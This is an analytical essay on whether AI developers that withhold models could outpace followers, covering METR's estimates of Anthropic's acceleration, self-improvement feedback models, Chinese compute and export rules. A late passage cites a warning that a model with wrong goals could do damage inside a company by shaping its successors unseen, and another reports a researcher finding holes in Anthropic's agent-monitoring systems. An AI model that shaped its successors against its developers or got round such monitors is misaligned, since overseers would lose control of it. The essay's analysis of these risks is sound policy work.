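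The estimate depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR also warns that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic was partly catching up with other leaders, its acceleration would overstate that of the frontier. But METR also notes that some growth rates had recently risen further, and that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

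Much of the evidence of acceleration comes from models that outsiders cannot use. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July and Models 3 and 4 by October. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a jump at Mythos. Adding the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders cannot check whether the internal models' scores mean what they seem to.

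#### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If a leader's pace in the catch-up model had doubled from 15 to 30 points a year, AI would have contributed about 12 of the extra 15 points. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but none accounts for how long it has lasted.

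The models contributed mainly as assistants. Anthropic's staff told METR that fully autonomous work played a smaller part but might soon play a larger one. Commenting on METR's findings, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR saw no sign that shortages of data, computing power or new ideas would stop further progress within a year, but it was not confident of this because its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

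Readers have to trust METR's judgement on the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free. Some outside forecasters found the results surprising. thezvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk handing others a road map. Evidently the company believes that competitors could use some of what it has learned even without its models. If so, a leader that wants to pull away has to keep its methods secret as well as its models, and those methods could still leak through gossip and job changes.

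### OpenAI's account and an independent test

OpenAI explains its own acceleration differently. Pachocki's perplexity series showed a steep improvement in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and "only in a smaller part to automation". AI did contribute meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Both companies' accounts could be right, since OpenAI's series covers only pre-training and Anthropic's index covers finished models. But OpenAI's experience shows that a leader can speed up sharply without its withheld models being the main cause.

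Pachocki expects that to change. He thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027. He bases this on mathematics, where OpenAI had posed open problems to its models for more than a year before one model began to solve them in quick succession. He also argues that deep learning has a long history of researchers missing simple insights for years. The analogy is weakened, as he partly concedes, by AI research's greater reliance on experiments. A mathematician can check a proof on paper, but a promising training method may take thousands of chips to test. A surge of this kind from a model that only OpenAI could use would be close to what premise 3 predicts.

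OpenAI has also set targets for automating research, including a full AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September it said that, by its own measurements, it had reached an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. An intern that needs this much supervision can still save a lot of time, but its reliance on people limits the feedback from better models to faster research.

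An independent test found a similar boundary between engineering and research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. The test covered only two questions, and the models were weaker than those Anthropic was using internally by October. Still, if the agents followers can buy are good at engineering but poor at judging what is worth finding out, a withheld model that was good at both would be a much larger advantage than one that only wrote code faster.

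### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

A leader whose pace doubles once and stays there is a smaller problem for followers than one whose pace keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Parker Whitfill, work out when the second would happen. In their baseline model, progress in algorithms feeds back in two ways. Past progress makes the next improvement easier or harder to find, and it produces more capable AI, which helps with the search. The acceleration sustains itself if

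direct effect of past progress + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The last two form a chain, so they multiply, and the loop weakens if either is weak. A shortage of human judgement, experiment compute or data can weaken the chain even after it has been strong for a while.

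Cunningham and colleagues then used real data to estimate that the loop would sustain itself only if each additional ECI point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Engineers' reports implied a gain of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. Over 14 points, roughly a year's progress at the public frontier, a 9% gain per point multiplies productivity by 3.3, and a 15% gain multiplies it by 7.1. On this estimate, published in September, the loop was not yet strong enough, though it was getting stronger.

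If productivity grows 9% per point, it doubles every eight points; at 15%, it doubles every five. In polls, Anthropic's staff reported that their productivity had doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model. Taken at face value, the polls would put the company past the threshold if fewer than five points separated the two models. The polls are too weak to settle this, and they measure the productivity of individuals, not of research as a whole. But they show that a small change in the numbers could reverse the conclusion.

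Even a doubling of the pace of research would not show whether a developer that withholds its models will pull away. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the feedback from AI improving AI to an epidemic, with a reproduction number that is above 1 when each improvement leads to larger ones in the next development cycle. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, for example because a company has invested heavily, and the number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible.

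Even self-sustaining progress might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish skill at improving AI on research benchmarks from the broader abilities that most of the economy needs. Optimising a training program gives quick, clear feedback, while running a business or a laboratory does not. A leader could therefore pull far ahead in designing algorithms but have a much smaller lead in products. METR's finding of a doubling on well-specified tasks does not rule this out.

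### Delaying a new model's use in research

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos throughout that time, so if he meant the company's lead in research, any speedup from using the model did not make up for the ground lost through the delay. But he may have meant only its lead in the models on sale, in which case his remark doesn't show how withholding Mythos affected research.

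In a 30 November essay, Amodei described a different kind of delay, which bears directly on premise 3. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on more capable successors, though it may use it for safety work. He wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the idea to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Outsiders would find Anthropic's rule hard to check because, as Tech Trenches points out, the company decides what counts as safety work.

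Such a rule would shorten the time in which only the leader benefits from its new model. Anthropic used Mythos internally for 105 days before it released Fable 5. A 14-day wait would have left it 91 days of exclusive use for capability research, a 60-day wait 45 days, and a 90-day wait 15 days. When delays are as short as most were in 2026, a legal waiting period could remove most of the research advantage of withholding a model. A leader that kept its model internal for a year would still have about nine months of exclusive use, even after a 90-day wait.

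## What followers could do if nothing were released

If the leading developers stopped releasing models, followers would still have their own researchers and models, and whatever chips they could buy, rent or smuggle. They could also steal weights or hire people who know how the hidden models work. Premise 4 is that none of this would replace what they had lost. In the catch-up model, once spillover has almost stopped, whether that is true depends mainly on *a*, the follower's own yearly progress.

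Leaders of Chinese AI laboratories disagree about their prospects. In January 2026 Tang Jie of Z.ai said the gap might widen because American developers never disclose many of their advanced models, according to Chip.pl's *Szanse Chin na wyprzedzenie USA w wyścigu o AI są małe* (2026). Lin Junyang, technical director of Alibaba's Qwen team, put the chance of overtaking the leading American companies within three to five years at less than 20%. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought the world's leading AI company might be Chinese by then, citing how fast China had scaled up electric cars.

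### Research without a leader to copy

DeepSeek has produced some of the best evidence that followers can invent things. One example is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind R1. Training of this kind needs some way to tell whether an attempt went better than expected. Developers had commonly trained a second large model to predict that. GRPO does without the second model. The first model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for the group:

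advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. If 15 of the 16 were right, each right answer would get only about 0.3. Training therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly. The developer also doesn't have to run the second model.

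DeepSeek's other well-known invention, multi-head latent attention (MLA), saves memory. A language model stores a set of numbers for every earlier token in a conversation, and in long conversations these fill much of a chip's memory. MLA stores a compressed version instead. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that this cut the memory needed for these numbers by 93% compared with its previous model, which lets the same chips serve more users or run more agents.

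Epoch AI cites DeepSeek's GRPO and MLA methods as signs of good research judgement. It adds that a shortage of chips pushes small laboratories to try risky ideas that might save a lot of computing power, while a leader with a far more expensive training run has more to lose from a failed experiment. But it expects followers, if anything, to find new methods more slowly than leaders. Scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had the chips to test ideas at scale. DeepSeek published GRPO and MLA, so its competitors could adopt them too. A follower would have to keep its own ideas secret for them to help it gain on the leaders.

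### How quickly an existing capability gets cheaper

Followers also benefit from time, because reaching a given level of capability takes less computing power each year. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the amount needed for language modelling halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), which is a nearly threefold fall per year (1.8-fold to 5.3-fold). In December 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, reported gains higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

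That month, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, argued for a much faster rate in a post called *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. Its data showed 16- to 26-fold annual falls for some levels of capability. One commenter found those figures reasonable for reaching a benchmark score but thought they overstated real catch-up progress, though the commenter also thought a threefold fall was too low.

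Estimates of how fast followers can catch up differ partly because they count different things. Those based on pre-training understate the speed because they leave out later training and distillation. The higher estimates, based on benchmark scores, can reflect both, but they probably overstate what followers could achieve alone, since followers couldn't distil new models if leaders released nothing.

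The rate matters a great deal to a follower with few chips. If c is the leader's present advantage in computing power, f the yearly gain in efficiency and h the yearly growth in the follower's own computing power, then

years to reach the leader's present level = log(c) / log(f × h)

The table uses c = 16, the ratio that 80,000 Hours gives for American to Chinese computing power. The first row represents a follower that makes only about half the usual progress in efficiency (1.7 × 1.7 is roughly 3).

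| Efficiency gain per year (f) | Months needed if the follower's computing power stays fixed | Months needed if it quadruples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 63 | 17 |
| 3 times | 30 | 13 |
| 16 times | 12 | 8 |
| 60 times | 8 | 6 |

At MIRI's headline rate, the number of chips hardly matters. At a threefold rate, a follower whose computing power stops growing needs 30 months to reach the leader's current level, and the leader will have advanced further by then. If both sides' computing power grows at the same rate, the lag stays at the time shown in the table, but if only the leader's grows, the lag keeps getting longer.

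### Automating research with their own models

A follower can run its own models on its own servers, where no leader can cut it off, and can keep using any open-weight model that others have released. Such models may already be quite useful for research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. By September, Z.ai had a model with cyber capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's, though nobody has shown that it is equally good at research.

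Followers can also use leaders' models for research while those models are on sale. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal infrastructure for model development, create reinforcement-learning environments and study new architectures. SenseTime allegedly used Claude to launch and monitor training runs. This help would end if leaders stopped selling access, but Alibaba would keep the infrastructure it had built.

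Anthropic has tried to stop followers from using its models for research assistance, as well as for distillation. It bans accounts and can demand proof of identity when it suspects an account belongs to a reseller or a user in China. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Research assistance is probably harder to detect than distillation, because a request to fix a training program looks much like ordinary software work and a follower may need only a few hundred good answers.

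Under Cotra's square-root formula, however, automation makes a follower's shortage of chips matter more. A follower with as many human researchers as the leader but a sixteenth of its chips works at a quarter of the leader's speed. If AI agents do all the research, the follower also has only a sixteenth of the labour, because the number of agents depends on chips, and its speed falls to a sixteenth of the leader's. This assumes that both use equally good models. A follower with worse models would be slower still, unless it could run many more agents per chip.

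### How much computing power followers have

Estimates of the American advantage range from about 5 to 1 to about 16 to 1, mostly because they count different things:

- In May 2025, the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China 15%, according to Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*. That is a ratio of five, and it counts chips by where they are, not by who uses them.
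- From 2022 to June 2026, the United States received about 72% of the world's new AI computing power and China less than 10%. These are Epoch AI's figures as relayed by an investors' newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. The ratio is above seven, and the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.
- The ratio of 16 apparently refers to training compute. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, attributes it to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which also estimated that distillation halves China's lag.

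80,000 Hours says China has a sixteenfold disadvantage in AI computing power overall, but that would fit poorly with the shares of new supply. The figure is more plausible as a ratio for training. 80,000 Hours also compares the think tank's estimated effect of distillation to having four times as many chips. This follows if capability depends on the logarithm of computing power, because a fourfold increase would then close half of a sixteenfold gap.

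ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought legally, smuggled, made in China or rented abroad. The total was equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, but ChinaTalk was confident of this only to within a factor of ten. A colleague's estimate, based on the work that Chinese AI systems do, was almost the same. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk assumed for the second estimate that 20% of the chips are working at any given moment. At 10%, the total would be about 5.6 million, and at 30%, about 1.9 million.

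The second estimate is more useful for its training figure. ChinaTalk estimated that all of China's model training and research needed the equivalent of only about 128,000 H100s. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of its computing power for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. The comparison is rough because ChinaTalk's figure is for the computing power the work requires, while Epoch AI's is for what a company has. But it suggests that Chinese developers, who also have to serve customers, have few chips left for experiments.

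China gets much of its AI computing power from American chips, and 80,000 Hours expects them to provide about two thirds of it by the end of 2027. The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips in January 2026, but the Chinese government told companies to hold off on buying them, to protect Chinese chipmakers. Chinese firms then bought more than a million graphics cards that fell just under the export limits. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's total AI computing power.

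Chinese chips are unlikely to fill the gap soon. Huawei is three to four years behind Nvidia, and Epoch AI does not expect it to close that distance before 2030, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Huawei also depends on stockpiled, smuggled or slower memory. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16% of Huawei's 2026 AI chips use fast memory made in China.

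### The rule on overseas data centres

Renting chips abroad had been the largest channel, according to 80,000 Hours. The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets it. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s.

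The rule also covers chips that a data centre already has if the owner starts using them for such a customer, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule counts linked data centres as one, so a company can't get round the limit by splitting a training run between connected sites. It also covers customers who train or provide models for Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so those companies can't simply hire a middleman.

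A follower with 750 H100s could still do a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in about five months. This assumes that the run takes about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is Epoch AI's estimate for R1, and that each chip manages 400 trillion useful operations a second. The follower might also run small experiments at several unconnected sites, each below the limit. But R1 came out in January 2025, and a flagship model of 2027 will need far more computation.

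Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. Its forecast that the time between releases would double assumes that it loses this overseas access entirely. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that capacity in China could not replace what it lost. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then slip to the middle of 2027. Moonshot has been trying to rent more chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. A worldwide rule would still restrict renting in Europe unless the data centre gets a licence, stays under the limit or uses chips that the rule doesn't cover.

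A longer interval between releases increases a company's average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier on its release day as before. If Moonshot released a model every 12 months instead of every six, the average age of its newest model would rise from three months to six, adding three months to its average lag. Chinese followers as a group would lose less if they released their models at different times.

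The rule had not had its full effect by early December 2026. Data-centre operators already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get licences. Moonshot is therefore predicting what would happen if the government refused those licences, and it may have underestimated how well it could adapt. If Moonshot is right, the rule weakens followers' own research and their ability to automate it, since both need chips.

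### Theft and hiring

Theft becomes more valuable as the lag grows, because a follower that is two years behind can save two years of work by stealing the leader's weights. In the catch-up model, if a follower with no spillover steals the leader's best model and can run it, the follower then gains 9 points a year while the leader gains 15. After a year it is 6 points behind, or just under five months. One successful theft a year would keep the lag from ever growing larger. In *AI 2027*, the fictional Chinese developer stays close in much this way.

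A leader can protect weights better when it doesn't have to serve them to millions of customers, but its internal systems have weaknesses too. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Because these systems oversee AI agents, the findings are weaker evidence of how well Anthropic keeps out foreign spies.

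The November rule formally rescinded a regulation that would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The practical effect is small because officials had already said they would not enforce the regulation. Stealing weights is still a crime.

Hiring is slower than theft but mostly legal. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A follower could afford to outbid the American companies for a few people. Reuters noted that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, which is enough to cover more than 400 junior salaries at the American companies for a year. Senior researchers earn far more, however, and persuading people to move to China is harder than paying them.

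A researcher who joins a follower from a leading developer doesn't bring a finished model, so the follower still needs chips to train its own. Leaders can also limit how many employees know about a hidden model, but a model that few people are allowed to use speeds up less research.

### Whether followers would keep sharing

If leaders released nothing, followers might stop sharing their weights and methods with one another. The best model on the market would probably be Chinese, and its developer could charge more for it by keeping the weights private. Chinese companies have reason to want the extra revenue, since the six leading ones together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours.

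In May 2026 Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen 3.7 Max private, but in July it released those of Qwen 3.8 Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (cited by Willison, 2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson suspected that a speech by Xi Jinping in favour of open source had influenced the change. If he is right, the Chinese government can get a company to release its weights even when the company would rather keep them private. Releasing weights has commercial advantages too. An analyst named Graylin told the German broadcaster DW that it lets Chinese laboratories enlist developers around the world to improve and test their models.

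If followers did become secretive, each would progress more slowly. Suppose 2 of the 9 points a follower adds every year come from studying its peers. Without those 2 points, and with no spillover from leaders, it would fall behind by another 6.4 months every year instead of 4.8. Chinese companies could avoid much of this loss by sharing methods privately or merging their efforts, as they do in *AI 2027*, but they compete for the same customers and would need a strong reason to cooperate.

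### A lead that rivals cannot see

Public rankings would leave out the leaders' hidden models. A rival government might treat the rankings as complete, or it might assume the worst about the missing models.

The United States made both kinds of mistake about the Soviet Union. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviets would most probably have their first atomic bomb in mid-1953. They tested one the next month, and within half a year President Truman had ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Later in the 1950s, American politicians feared a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, intelligence analysts had concluded that the Soviets had no more than about 25 launchers for them, but the United States went on to deploy about a thousand Minuteman missiles.

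A government that underestimates a hidden AI lead may see little need for an agreement, or for preparing its own defences, until a demonstration shocks it. One that overestimates the lead may spend heavily on catching up, order more theft, or consider sabotage before the leader becomes too strong. It could also conclude that the race is lost and try to negotiate, but the United States responded to the supposed missile gap by building more missiles. The leader's own government can also misjudge the lead, because it doesn't automatically know what its companies have built.

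### Disclosure without release

Leaders could reduce this uncertainty by describing their internal models without giving anyone access. Current laws require little of this. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both require quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that these summaries are confidential and that nobody independently checks them. The European Union's code of practice requires detailed reports when a developer puts a model on the market, but for purely internal models the main document is a more general safety framework.

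These laws require the most public disclosure when a developer releases a model. SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model publicly. AI Futures Notes raises the concern that rules like this will widen the gap between internal and public models. A developer that never releases a model may never have to publish the report.

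Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose how their internal models score on a few research benchmarks, what share of internal AI use runs on those models, and how the models differ from public ones. Developers would update the benchmark scores after each major change or every 90 days. The paper acknowledges that this could reveal a company's plans. News that a competitor had moved many of its chips to internal research could also push others to do the same. The paper suggests publishing summaries, delaying some details, and giving the most sensitive ones only to regulators or trusted auditors.

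Confidential reports would help Washington or Brussels, but they would not help Beijing estimate the size of an American lead. For that, the figures have to be public and rivals have to believe them. OpenAI's perplexity chart and Anthropic's capability index are early examples, but the companies chose what to publish. METR's outside review of Anthropic adds some credibility, but readers must take much of it on trust, and Globaia notes that Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

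AI Futures Notes goes further and argues for releasing the models. It mainly warns that a model with the wrong goals could do the decisive damage inside the company, by automating research and shaping its successors before any customer sees them. Safety checks that delay only public release would come too late to prevent this, and the delay would keep outsiders from noticing the danger. It therefore recommends against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use. For models that can do nearly all AI research, its preferred policy is to release them before using them for research internally.

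The essay tentatively suggests that the benefits of early release outweigh the help it gives rivals. In the catch-up model, if leaders released each model at once instead of after 105 days, followers would eventually be three and a half months closer to the true frontier. Early release could also help criminals. AI Futures Notes says delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, but its effect over one to five years is unclear, because defenders also need access and a sudden large release could catch society unprepared.

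A leader would give up much less of its lead by publishing a model's scores than by releasing the model, because followers can't train on a score. They would learn that a certain level of performance is possible, but most of them already assume that the leaders have better models than they sell. However, independent researchers still couldn't examine the hidden model, and no one outside the company could use it.
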